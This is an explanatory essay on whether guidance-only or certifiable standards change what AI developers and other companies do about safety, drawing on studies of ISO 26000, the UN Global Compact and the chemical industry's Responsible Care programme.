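# Certifiable and Guidance-Only Standards as Means of Changing What AI Developers Do

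## How guidance standards and certifiable standards work

A standard is a published document that describes an agreed way of doing something, such as cutting a screw thread or running a safety department. Companies mostly follow standards by choice, although a customer's contract or a law can make one compulsory. Guidance standards only give advice, while certifiable standards set requirements that an outside auditor can check a company against before issuing a certificate. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now work with both kinds, and it matters which of them, if either, changes what they do about safety. Most of the measured evidence on this comes from older industries such as chemicals and manufacturing.

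The best-known publisher of standards is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies with its secretariat in Geneva. It has 172 members and issued 1,533 new standards in 2024, according to ISO's *Shaping the future through standards*.

### "Should" and "shall"

The difference between advice and requirement comes down to a verb. In ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2015), the rulebook for firms that issue certificates, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and ISO drafts its other standards in the same way. Here is an invented pair of clauses for an AI developer:

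- The developer *should* test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release.
- The developer *shall* test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release, and *shall* keep the results.

A guidance standard, such as ISO 26000 on social responsibility, contains only recommendations, written with "should". A certifiable standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on the management of AI, contains requirements that an auditor can check, written with "shall". Suppose a company releases a model without testing it. If the standard only recommends testing, an auditor has nothing to record. If testing is required, the auditor asks for the results and, when the company cannot produce them, records a nonconformity, which is ISO's term for an unmet requirement.

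A clause can use the word "shall" and still demand little. For example, "The developer shall decide which tests are appropriate" is a requirement, but a company might well satisfy it by deciding on very few tests and recording its reasons.

### Who writes, who audits and who pays

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, and it has no authority over the firms that do, according to its *How much does a certification cost*. In 2024 its total revenue was 49.9 million Swiss francs, including 22.6 million in membership fees, 14.9 million in royalties from members that sell its standards, and 7.0 million in net sales. Its accounts list no share of audit fees, but ISO gains a little from the demand for certification because a company that wants a certificate will usually buy the standard first.

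A certification body, usually a commercial firm, carries out the audit, and the client chooses and pays it. Its auditors visit the client, interview people and read records. They class a fault as major if it affects the ability of the client's system to achieve its intended results, and as minor otherwise. Because auditors look only at samples, ISO warns that no audit guarantees full conformity. If the certification body finds enough evidence of conformity, it issues a certificate stating which products, sites and activities the audit covered. Surveillance audits and a full recertification follow.

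Accreditation is the approval of a certification body as competent. An accreditation body, generally a national one, carries out the assessment, and the certification body generally pays it a fee. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, notes that surveillance continues after the approval. According to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, each certification body decides for itself whether to seek accreditation, so a company can hold a certificate from a firm that no accreditation body has examined. Such a firm may still be reputable, but a buyer has less evidence that it is competent.

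An international association of accreditation bodies is at the top of the chain. Since 1 January 2026 this has been Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which replaced the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and a sister organisation for laboratories. It relies on peer evaluation, in which accreditation bodies assess one another against a common standard, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). Money moves up the chain from the company being audited. The customers and members of the public who are supposed to rely on the certificate usually don't choose the auditor or pay for the audit.

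### Systems and results

Many of the best-known certifiable standards are management-system standards, which cover how an organisation sets aims, assigns duties, checks results and corrects faults. A performance standard instead sets the required result, such as a limit on the sulphur a chimney may emit or a requirement that a chatbot refuse at least 99 of every 100 dangerous requests in a given test. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, point out that certified management standards specify internal practices and do not constrain the quality or nature of a business's output.

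A management-system certificate is meant to demonstrate, among other things, that a system can consistently achieve the organisation's "stated policy and objectives", which the organisation sets itself. Developers with very different targets can therefore hold the same certificate. For example, if the standard sets no deadline for investigating safety incidents, a developer that aims to investigate each one within a day and another that allows itself three months can both be certified, provided each meets its own target.

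This design still has advantages. One text can serve both a bakery and an AI laboratory, and it ages slowly, which is useful in a field that changes as quickly as AI. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) found that methods for verifying fairness, explainability, safety and security were still under development. It recommended that certification schemes emphasise lasting governance criteria and adjust technical criteria as the technology changed. A duty to choose suitable tests and act on the results would still apply to a model built in 2026, even though a pass mark on a 2021 test would mean little by then. The value of that duty would depend on how well the company chose its tests.

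### Why a certificate might change conduct

The most direct reason for a developer to get certified is that buyers ask for it. A buyer can try out an AI system but cannot see how the developer built it. Cihon and colleagues use the term "Potemkin attributes" for qualities that outsiders cannot detect without inside information, such as whether a developer tested its model rigorously before release. King and colleagues give an earlier example from the car industry, in which Ford could not observe whether its supplier Bridgestone-Firestone was keeping up the process controls that prevent tyres from failing. Quality management broke down at one plant during a strike, and both companies suffered severe losses.

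Ford, General Motors and Toyota all announced that they would give preference to facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. In a sample of 7,899 American manufacturing facilities, King and colleagues found that a facility was more likely to be certified the farther it was from its likely buyers. This fits the idea that certificates serve buyers who cannot inspect a facility themselves. The finding is evidence about why firms seek certificates, but it doesn't show much about how they behave afterwards.

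The audit itself may also help. An outside auditor may notice, for example, that nobody has reviewed the incident log since spring. The rules for certification bodies provide for an analysis of the cause and a check that the correction worked. Preparing for the audit may matter even more, because to have test records ready, the company has to run the tests on a schedule and put someone in charge of them. If it appoints someone to sign off each release, that person can also refuse to sign.

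How much can a buyer infer from a certificate? King and colleagues borrow their answer from the economist Michael Spence, who worked it out in 1973 for college diplomas. Let the certificate be worth *B* to the company that holds it, in extra sales or better prices. It separates careful companies from careless ones when

*cost to a careful company < B < cost to a careless company.*

For example, *B* might be $100,000. A careful developer already tests its models and keeps records, so certification costs it $60,000 in fees and staff time. A careless developer would first have to build a testing team, bringing its total cost to $150,000. The careful developer would gain $40,000 by applying and the careless one would lose $50,000, so only the careful one applies and the buyer can trust the certificate.

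Now suppose the auditor only reads documents. The careful developer spends $20,000 to hand over its existing procedures. The careless one pays a consultant $30,000 to write similar procedures, which its staff never open. Both sums are well below the certificate's $100,000 value, so both companies get certified. This can continue even if buyers know that some certified developers are careless. Suppose they know that only four in ten are careful, and assume that any developer without a certificate is careless. The certificate is then worth about $40,000, four-tenths of its old value but still more than either company paid. Both kinds of developer therefore keep getting certified to avoid being taken for careless.

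Cihon and colleagues draw design advice from the management literature that fits this calculation. Assessors should collect their own evidence rather than rely only on the applicant's documents, and they should keep assessing over time, because both make pretence harder. The assessment should not be so onerous that it deters good applicants, but failing it should have serious consequences for the applicant. Under ISO's rulebook, it is likewise essential that certification bodies base their decisions on objective evidence they have obtained themselves. Written records also count as evidence, though, so much depends on whether the auditor also talks to staff and watches them work.

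A certificate can separate careful companies from careless ones without changing either. Spence's diploma could mark out productive workers even if college taught them nothing, and in the example with the thorough audit, neither developer changed how it tests. But if *B* rises to $200,000 and the audit stays thorough, the careless developer has a reason to spend the $150,000 to build the testing team. Although buyers can then no longer tell from the certificate which developer was careful all along, more developers test their models, which is better for safety.

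### What guidance can do

Guidance can reach more developers than a certifiable standard because it involves no audit fee and a small company or an open-source team can adopt one chapter and leave the rest. It can also cover the many issues in AI for which nobody has yet devised a test that an auditor could apply.

A guidance standard also gives nobody a reason to aim at the checklist. When a certificate depends on certain items, staff will put their effort into those items, whether or not they matter most that year. Cihon and colleagues imagine a rule that requires developers to use a particular dataset because it represents different groups of people well. The rule could keep developers using that dataset after better ones appear. They also describe a "waterbed effect", in which reducing one problem makes another worse, as when a performance requirement for AI systems increases their energy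 use. In such cases, every company can meet the criteria honestly and the scheme can still fail to achieve its purpose.

The remedy that Cihon and colleagues report is for a scheme to rely less on rigid rules and more on an organisation's internal culture, so that people do the right thing as circumstances dictate. That comes close to an argument for guidance, which lets the engineer who knows the system use judgment. But careful and careless companies alike can claim to follow guidance with almost no effort or expense, so by Spence's condition buyers learn almost nothing from the claim. Guidance probably helps most when people already want to act well and are unsure how. It seems unlikely to change the behaviour of a company that does not care.

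### Symbolic adoption, greenwashing and audit capture

Symbolic adoption means holding a certificate or signing a code while daily practice stays the same. A company may sincerely write an excellent policy but never change the deadlines that make it impossible to follow. Cihon and colleagues note that organisations sometimes adopt one part of a scheme in substance and another part for show. Both guidance standards and certifiable standards can be adopted symbolically. An audit makes this harder, but King and colleagues observe that an outside audit neither guarantees honesty nor prevents a company from changing its practices once it has the certificate.

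Greenwashing is claiming better conduct than the facts support. The word comes from environmental advertising but applies equally to claims about safety, and writers on AI also use the term "ethics washing". Unlike symbolic adoption of a standard, greenwashing requires an audience. One easy way to do it is to obscure what a certificate covers. For example, a developer whose certificate covers one customer-service product might display it on a page about all its models, and few readers would ask for the scope statement.

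Audit capture occurs when an auditor's judgement shifts in favour of the client it depends on for business. ISO's rulebook recognises that a certification body's revenue comes from its client, and lists this as a potential threat to impartiality. It also lists familiarity, where an auditor trusts people instead of seeking evidence, and intimidation, such as the threat of replacement. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, treats salespeople whose pay depends on a positive decision as having a conflict of interest, and bars them from taking part in certifying any client they brought in. ACCREDIA (2019), the Italian accreditation body, considers certification bodies that have few clients and need the revenue from every one, and those that work for a single or dominant client. An auditor that specialised in the few companies building the most advanced AI models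 would be in much the same position.

Capture seldom requires a bribe. An auditor who gives a good customer the benefit of the doubt on twenty small points has done enough.

### Did conduct change because of the standard?

The test for a standard of either kind is whether companies change what they do because of it. The hardest part is showing that the standard caused the change, since companies choose whether to adopt it and those that do may have been different from the start. The table below uses invented figures for serious safety incidents per company per year, before and after some of the companies obtained a certificate, and gives two versions of what might have happened to the certified group.

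| Companies | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never certified | 16 | 14 | −2 |
| Certified, version A | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Certified, version B | 10 | 5 | −5 |

In version A, the certified companies already had six fewer incidents than the others before any audits, because the more careful companies were the ones that applied. A prior difference of this sort is a selection effect. Anyone who compares the two groups only afterwards, when the counts are 8 and 14, may wrongly credit the certificate with preventing six incidents. Incidents also fell by two in both groups, perhaps because the whole industry had better tools, so looking only at the certified companies over time would not show the certificate's effect either.

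Difference-in-differences avoids both errors by comparing the two changes. In version A the calculation is (8 − 10) − (14 − 16) = 0, so the certificate had no effect. In version B it is (5 − 10) − (14 − 16) = −3, so the certificate prevented three incidents per company per year.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the certificate. This assumption fails if, for example, a company hires a new head of safety who applies for the certificate and separately rewrites the release procedure. Incident counts can also mislead, because a company that improves its routines may record faults it used to overlook and so appear to get worse. King and colleagues used a related method on the factories they studied. They predicted each facility's environmental performance from its performance the year before, and added a separate constant for each facility to account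 for lasting traits that no database records, such as conscientious management.

Researchers can rarely measure the effects of guidance standards as well as those of certifiable standards. They can obtain lists of which companies hold a certificate and since when, but a company can adopt a recommendation privately, and no register records it. Certifiable standards have therefore been measured far more, for reasons unrelated to whether they work better.

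## ISO 26000: social responsibility guidance that cannot be certified

ISO 26000 is an international standard on social responsibility, meaning an organisation's duties towards the people and places its work affects. ISO published it on 1 November 2010, after five years of drafting, as guidance that organisations could not be certified against. Some of those involved had wanted a certifiable standard, and certification firms were selling "ISO 26000 certificates" before the final text was published.

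### How ISO settled on guidance

Consumer organisations started the work that led to ISO 26000. In June 2002, after scandals at Nike's Asian suppliers and at Enron, ISO's consumer policy committee held a workshop in Trinidad for nearly a hundred consumer representatives and two people from industry. The workshop report called for a management-system standard on corporate responsibility. *Temptations of ISO 26000* (Gürtler, 2012) describes what followed from the perspective of European industry, which Gürtler represented. In the advisory group that ISO set up in 2003, consumer bodies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) demanded a certifiable standard like ISO 9001, the quality management standard. Industry, labour and government rejected this.

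The camps may have been less clearly divided than that. Ward (2011), who took part in the later talks for an environmental institute, records in *The ISO 26000 International Guidance Standard on Social Responsibility* that the representative of the conservation group WWF filed a minority opinion asking ISO to state more clearly that the document would be guidance, mainly for business. Many in industry feared that NGOs would use a standard on corporate responsibility against them. The advisory group responded by dropping the word "corporate", so that the standard would apply to organisations of every kind.

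The group's 2004 report gave other reasons for caution. The group thought social responsibility was too complex and changed too quickly for ISO to harmonise the commitments organisations should make. It also wanted ISO to recognise that setting social obligations was the job of governments and intergovernmental bodies. ISO accepted the advice, and in January 2005 it approved a project description that required the drafters to write "should" throughout and ruled out third-party certification.

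A working group then wrote the text. Its members came from consumer bodies, government, industry, labour and NGOs, with a sixth group made up mostly of academics, consultants and standards bodies. More than 200 people attended the first meeting, in Brazil in March 2005, which Ward calls chaotic. The last meeting, in Copenhagen in May 2010, had 470 people, including observers.

The national delegations that negotiated ISO 26000 argued hard over its wording, so they evidently expected it to have some effect even though no one could be certified to it. The second-to-last draft advised against discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation, and many delegations objected that this conflicted with their religion, laws or culture. Eighteen of the 78 votes were against that draft, and two more votes against it would have forced another round. The negotiators replaced "sexual orientation" with "personal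 relationships". In the final ballot, 93% of the 77 votes counted were in favour, while the United States, India, Cuba, Turkey and Luxembourg voted against.

### What the standard contains

The text runs to 106 pages and sets out seven principles: accountability, transparency, ethical behaviour, and respect for stakeholder interests, the rule of law, international norms of behaviour and human rights. Most of the advice falls under seven "core subjects":

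- organisational governance
- human rights
- labour practices
- the environment
- fair operating practices, such as avoiding corruption
- consumer issues
- community involvement and development

All seven subjects are meant to be relevant to every organisation, but each covers several narrower issues, and an organisation selects the ones relevant to it. The standard phrases even legal duties as advice, for example "an organization should accept that respect for the rule of law is mandatory".

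The opening clause of ISO 26000, on scope, describes the standard as "not intended or appropriate for certification purposes or regulatory or contractual use". It adds that any offer to certify, or claim to be certified, would be a misrepresentation and a misuse. The exclusion of contractual use matters as much as the ban on certificates. Ford and Toyota could favour suppliers certified to ISO 14001, but a buyer who wrote ISO 26000 into a supply contract would go against the standard's terms. This removes much of the commercial reward that might persuade a reluctant company to adopt the standard.

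### Certificates for a standard without requirements

The IAF's member accreditation bodies resolved in Shanghai in November 2010 that there would be no accredited certification to ISO 26000. In a joint statement with ISO, published by ANSI, the IAF urged certification bodies not to offer it and asked them to report misuse. ISO called the matter "crystal clear" in a press release.

Certification firms began issuing ISO 26000 certificates before the standard was published. Gürtler kept a public log of such cases, *Misconceptions and Misuse*. A Hong Kong firm, ACI, issued a certificate against a working draft in August 2009. Swiss TS, an accredited certification body, certified a division of the retailer Coop in July 2010, three months before publication. Bureau Veritas included ISO 26000 in a package of certificates for Air France's maintenance business in November 2010. In 2012 a company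 in Málaga announced an "ISO 26000 evaluation certificate" from Bureau Veritas, which few members of the public would have distinguished from an ordinary certificate.

ISO had little power to stop this. Its Secretary-General wrote to Swiss TS, which withdrew the certificate, although a copy was still online more than a year later. Two other companies corrected their websites. In many of the remaining cases, ISO's follow-up committee for the standard left the matter to the national standards body. The Swiss accreditation service told certification bodies that it could not forbid such audits if they were conducted outside the accreditation. It recommended that they call the resulting document a "confirmation".

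Writing a new standard was a more lasting way around the ban. Denmark's DS 49001, Austria's ONR 192500 and Spain's RS 10 each turned the advice of ISO 26000 into requirements. IQNet, a network of certification bodies, followed with its own SR 10. Gürtler calls these "copycat standards". FIDH, the international human rights federation, says in its guide *ISO* that nothing in ISO 26000 prevents a country from writing such a standard. Danish Standards (2020) listed DS 49001 next to ISO 26000 in its catalogue. These standards are easy to confuse with ISO 26000. When an Austrian gas company was certified to ONR 192500 in 2011, newspapers reported that it was certified to ISO 26000.

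ISO's later documents were also guidance. ISO (2017) published IWA 26, a workshop agreement that explained how an organisation with a certified management system could use ISO 26000 within that system. ISO withdrew it in August 2023. The European edition, ISO's *Guidance on social responsibility* (2020), came out on 21 October 2020 and kept the wording against certification.

On a related subject, however, ISO has since developed the kind of standard it rejected in 2004. ISO/UNDP 53001, developed with the United Nations Development Programme, is a management-system standard with requirements, for organisations that want to contribute to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Danish Standards, which led the work for ISO, wrote in *Denmark to lead UN collaboration on international standard for SDGs* (2023) that many companies wanted to support the goals but that there was a great risk of ineffective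 measures and "SDG-washing". The final draft dates from March 2026, according to DIN's *Management systems for United Nations Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs)*, and the certification body DNV already advertises audits in *ISO/UNDP 53001 certification*.

### Would certification have defeated the purpose?

Gürtler distinguishes substantive social responsibility, which means finding out what people need and acting on it, from formal social responsibility, which means meeting a scheme's requirements on the day of the audit. His example of the substantive kind is a carpenter in the Swabian Alps who pays for the apprenticeship of a boy whose father has just died, which no checklist would have required. Gürtler fears that managers who hold a certificate will feel they have done enough and stop talking to the people their company affects. He quotes one manager who was proud of a certificate "because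 this way we get rid of all external discussions".

These anecdotes come from a participant on industry's side, and some of them prove little. The carpenter needed neither a certificate nor a guidance standard. Gürtler also repeats a report that children disappeared from an Indian quarry as soon as the inspector arrived. That is a good argument for unannounced visits, but it gives no reason to think written advice would have got the children out. A manager could also feel as satisfied after endorsing ISO 26000 as after passing an audit.

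Some research on other standards supports a narrower version of the argument. In *Social responsibility standardization*, Castka and Balzarova (2008) reviewed studies of companies certified to management standards. Companies that sought certification to improve their own work tended to outperform those that did so because of outside pressure. Castka and Balzarova, who were nominated experts in the ISO 26000 talks, concluded that a certifiable version would draw in many companies that wanted only the certificate. They also doubted that certification bodies could find enough auditors competent in everything from emissions to human rights.

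Their point about auditors is strong, given the breadth of the seven subjects. The point about motives is weaker, because companies that want to improve may do better with or without a certificate. A company that seeks a certificate only to please a customer may improve less than one that wants to improve, but more than it would have if left alone. Settling the matter would require comparing reluctant companies with and without certificates.

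Hemphill (2013) argues in *The ISO 26000 guidance on social responsibility international standard* that the lack of certification makes it harder to assess whether the standard works. This is partly right, since a register of certificates shows who adopted a standard and when. But an auditor can confirm that a company has a human rights policy without measuring whether anyone's rights are better protected, so researchers still need a separate measure of conduct. They can also list adopters without audits if companies have to sign up publicly.

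### Who uses it?

Nobody knows how many organisations use ISO 26000. Ten years after its publication, Staffan Söderberg, vice-chair of the working group, said that more than 80 countries had adopted it, according to the Dutch website Duurzaam Ondernemen. That figure does not show how many companies have read the standard or changed anything because of it.

There are reasons to expect only modest use of ISO 26000. Castka and Balzarova favoured guidance but conceded that managers showed little interest in ISO's existing guidance standards, partly because guidance, unlike a certificate, brings the manager in charge no recognition. By 2006, 129,199 organisations held certificates to ISO 14001, while practitioners made little use of the guidance documents in the same family. Hemphill adds that ISO 26000 is too broad to be useful in particular industries, and too costly and time-consuming for many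 small and medium-sized firms to implement. Firms pay no audit fee, but someone still has to work through 106 pages and decide what applies. Members of the working group asked ISO to make the standard free, but ISO refused. In 2012 a copy cost from about €30 in South Africa to €171 in the United States.

Companies that use ISO 26000 are hard to count because no register lists them and it is unclear how much of the guidance a company must follow to qualify as a user. The easiest companies to find are those that advertised an ISO 26000 certificate, and they had misunderstood or misused the standard.

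For the same reasons, there seems to be no study comparing companies' conduct before and after they took up ISO 26000 with that of similar companies that did not. Hemphill and Ward analysed the text and the politics behind it, but Ward expressly did not consider its likely uptake. FIDH judged the standard's content and potential use too vague to assess. It is therefore unknown whether ISO 26000 has changed what companies do.

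### A code with a membership list: the UN Global Compact

There is better evidence for a similar code, the United Nations Global Compact. Launched in July 2000, it is a set of principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. It overlaps with ISO 26000, and ISO agreed in 2006 that its standard needed to be consistent with the Compact's ten principles. The Compact has no certification either, but companies that adopt it have to sign up, so researchers know which ones did and when.

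Joining the Compact requires a letter of support from the company's chief executive. Members must then report on their progress every year, but nobody verifies the reports. Until 2009, the Compact removed a company from its list after four years without a report; since then, it has done so after two. John Ruggie, who designed much of the scheme, described its core as a "learning forum" in which good practice would drive out bad through dialogue and transparency. Critics called it "bluewashing", after the UN's blue flag, because companies could associate themselves with the UN without changing what they did.

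Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, tested these views using data from 2000 to 2010 on 2,950 listed American companies, only 42 of which were members. They measured outcomes with ratings from KLD, a firm that scored companies each year on lists of "strengths" and "concerns". Strengths included recycling programmes and written human rights policies, which are fairly cheap to adopt. Concerns included hazardous waste, substantial emissions and labour controversies in the supply chain, which cost more to fix. Earlier research had found that KLD's environmental concerns tracked actual pollution, but its environmental strengths did not.

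The main analysis was a difference-in-differences comparison. In simplified form, it estimated

*rating = company constant + year constant + β × membership + adjustments for size and profit.*

The two constants remove lasting differences between companies and changes common to all of them, so β is the extra change among companies that joined. Berliner and Prakash counted a company as a member only from the year after it joined. The table gives their estimates of β in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely companies' scores vary. A higher number of concerns is worse.

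| Comparison | Strengths | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | +1.45 | +0.71 |
| Members and five similar companies each, matched on size and profit | +0.96 | +0.49 |
| The same, matched within each sector | +0.89 | +0.36 |
| All companies, with membership predicted from that of other firms in the sector | +5.08 | +3.53 |

The estimate for all companies is about one additional strength and half an additional concern per member. Members added policies and programmes, but their record on problems that are expensive to fix got worse relative to other companies. Berliner and Prakash conclude that members benefited from the goodwill attached to the UN's name while avoiding expensive changes.

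The evidence is fairly strong that joining brought no improvement on the costly problems, because every version of the analysis supports that conclusion. It is less certain that joining made conduct worse, because there were only 42 members and they had more concerns than other companies before they joined. Some may have joined because they expected trouble that would have come anyway. The estimates in the last row are so large that they probably reflect something besides the Compact, such as controversies that affected whole sectors at once.

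Raters might also have scrutinized members more closely. Berliner and Prakash tested this with a separate model and found signs that raters looked harder for members' strengths, but no signs that they looked harder for concerns. The rise in concerns remained in this model, though with weaker statistical support, and the model could not include the company constants.

Defenders of the Compact have mostly answered other criticisms. Georg Kell, its head, told Deen (2010) in *Bluewashing Has Become a Very Risky Business*, an interview that predates the study, that the Compact deliberately kept its entry barrier low so that companies with serious problems could join and learn. That would explain why members start out with more concerns, but not why the number grows after they join. In *Global Sustainability Governance and the UN Global Compact*, Rasche and Waddock (2014) replied to two other critics,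 Sethi and Schepers, who had examined the Compact's governance and procedures. They called several of the criticisms partly misleading and argued that the critics had neglected the Compact's historical and political context. Thrall (2021) found one difference in members' favour, which is that they are more likely to respond publicly to human rights allegations. A response may matter to the people who made the allegation, but a company can respond without changing its practices.

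The most important qualification is that privately held companies had significantly fewer harmful environmental, social and governance incidents after joining the Compact, while companies listed on the stock market did not. Jun Li and Andrew Wu of the University of Michigan found this in worldwide data from 2007 to 2015. Kosdrosky (2017) reports that they attribute the difference to short-term pressure from shareholders, and that listed companies with consumer brands were an exception because their customers reward good conduct. Berliner and Prakash had studied only listed companies, so the two results are compatible. A code without audits may have little effect on companies unless their owners or customers want them to change.

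Berliner and Prakash blame the poor results on the lack of monitoring and penalties. Their data cannot confirm this, because every member faced the same weak rules and no audited version of the Compact existed for comparison. The chemical industry's Responsible Care code offers a more direct test, since it began without outside audits and added them later.

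## Responsible Care: a chemical industry code before and after certification

Responsible Care is the American chemical industry's code of conduct on health, safety and the environment. At first, companies judged their own compliance, but from 2005 they had to obtain certificates from outside auditors. Economists have measured pollution and accidents at members' plants in both periods.

### A code without outside checks

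In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and another leak followed at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the American public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls showed that people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A careful company therefore suffered for the accidents of careless ones and could do little about it alone.

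The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as emergency response and pollution prevention. Members had to adopt the codes, but the codes set no limits on emissions or accidents. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

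Each member company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could revoke membership but had never done so for a breach of the code, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, tested the code's promise that members would be open about their policies by telephoning 192 member facilities with nine questions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced a voluntary review in which people from other chemical companies examined a member's management systems. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary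 Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) notes that this was not an audit and did not identify breaches of the law or measure emissions. When the group repeated its calls in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give the information the code required.

### Pollution before certification

King and Lenox, who later worked on the ISO 14001 study described earlier, followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. Their data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which American plants report their toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each facility and year they then calculated

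*relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a facility of that size and sector.*

The companies that took part in 1990 already polluted more than others in their sectors, which is a selection effect. Members also improved more slowly than non-members afterwards. But when King and Lenox added a separate constant for each company or facility, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. This second estimate relied only on companies that joined or left during the study, and most members had belonged from the start. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the code did harm, but more confident that it brought no improvement.

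Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the same decade, so a member could truthfully have announced large reductions while doing no better than companies outside the programme.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that few companies in this study had changed their membership and that the figures it used to adjust for output were unreliable. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. To account better for companies' own reasons for joining, they used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a company joins but should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied.

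Gamper-Rabindran and Finger use Dow Chemical as an example. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs the company less, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to belong to a member. The pressure in New Jersey does not itself clean up the Louisiana plant, so any change there that goes with it can be credited to membership. The reasoning fails if Dow develops cleaner equipment in New Jersey and then installs it in Louisiana. They checked for this with statistical tests.

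Their published results, from 2013, cover 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of reductions. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since an earlier version of the analysis, with 2,735 plants, found increases of 7–9% in pollution relative to plant size in several specifications and no significant change in others.

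King and Lenox suggest that a pollution code could increase pollution because membership works as a kind of insurance. When every company displays the same emblem, outsiders find it harder to pick out the worst ones, which then feel less pressure to improve. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members had fewer planned safety inspections than other companies, and possibly more lenient ones. The industry's shared reputation also became less fragile. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that accidents at one company did less harm to other chemical companies after the programme began. Members thus received some of the programme's benefits well before they needed a certificate.

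### Accidents before certification

The early code seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years, 1988 to 2001. Using instrumental variables, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants of non-members, the estimate was 0.66 per 100.

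The smaller estimate is easier to believe, because Li and colleagues counted only about 0.7 accidents in total per 100 plants a year in data from 1995 to 2010. The rate may have been higher in the earlier period. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

An explosion can destroy a company's own equipment and injure its staff, whereas people outside the plant breathe most of its routine emissions. Companies therefore had a reason to use good advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checked. But the benefit may not have lasted. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues found no significant effect of membership on accidents between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the gains were limited to the early years, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

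### The change to certification

By 2002 the code had lost much of its purpose. Laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities it had originally required, up from 13% in 1988, and some companies had begun to distance themselves from it. That year the association announced a new management system and compulsory certification. It responded to newspaper coverage of the research on members' pollution by saying that it had already replaced the old codes (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

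From 2005, members had to obtain certificates, completing the first round by the end of 2007 and renewing every three years. They could choose between a certificate for the Responsible Care Management System and one called RC14001, which adds health, safety and security to ISO 14001, the environmental standard on which the association modelled its certification. Accredited firms audited each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. The association itself sets the criteria that individual auditors must meet, according to Ballerum on the website *The Auditor Online*.

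Companies now faced written requirements and an outside auditor. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care 14001 Technical Specification* (2005) marks 12 of its 24 pages as auditable. But both certificates were still for management systems, and neither required a plant to keep its emissions to a set level.

### Emissions and accidents after certification

Two studies use difference-in-differences to compare members' plants with other American chemical plants before and after 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, examined emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on them, on average. The result held across models with different assumptions, and the study also used instrumental variables to account for companies' reasons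 for joining.

In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) tested whether certification made accidents rarer or less severe, using 10,315 yearly records for the same period from 1,136 facilities owned by 566 companies. Again, the estimated effect was not statistically significant.

A supplement by Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017) shows how precise such estimates are. The table below uses its larger sample of 20,281 yearly records. The 95% confidence interval, calculated here from the standard errors, gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Negative numbers mean certification reduced harm.

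| Outcome, per 100 facilities a year | Estimated effect of certification | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | +0.09 | −0.46 to +0.64 |
| Injuries | −2.4 | −7.5 to +2.8 |
| Hospitalisations | −2.5 | −7.0 to +2.1 |

All three intervals include zero. For the smaller sample that the published study used, the estimates for injuries and hospitalisations were both about −4.1, and neither was significant.

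One model in the supplement estimates the effect of membership separately for the years before and after certification began. Members' plants had a somewhat higher accident risk than other plants in 1995–2004, though the difference was not significant. They had a lower risk in 2005–2010, but that difference was only weakly significant. This is slight evidence of a benefit, since so many other models showed no effect.

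The association gives a more favourable account. In its overview, the American Chemistry Council's *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry*, it presents the audits as confirmation that companies have carried out its requirements. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits. It also lists improvements since 2017:

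- hazardous air pollutants down 6%
- sulphur oxide emissions intensity down 39%
- nitrogen oxide emissions intensity down 15%
- greenhouse gas intensity down 14%

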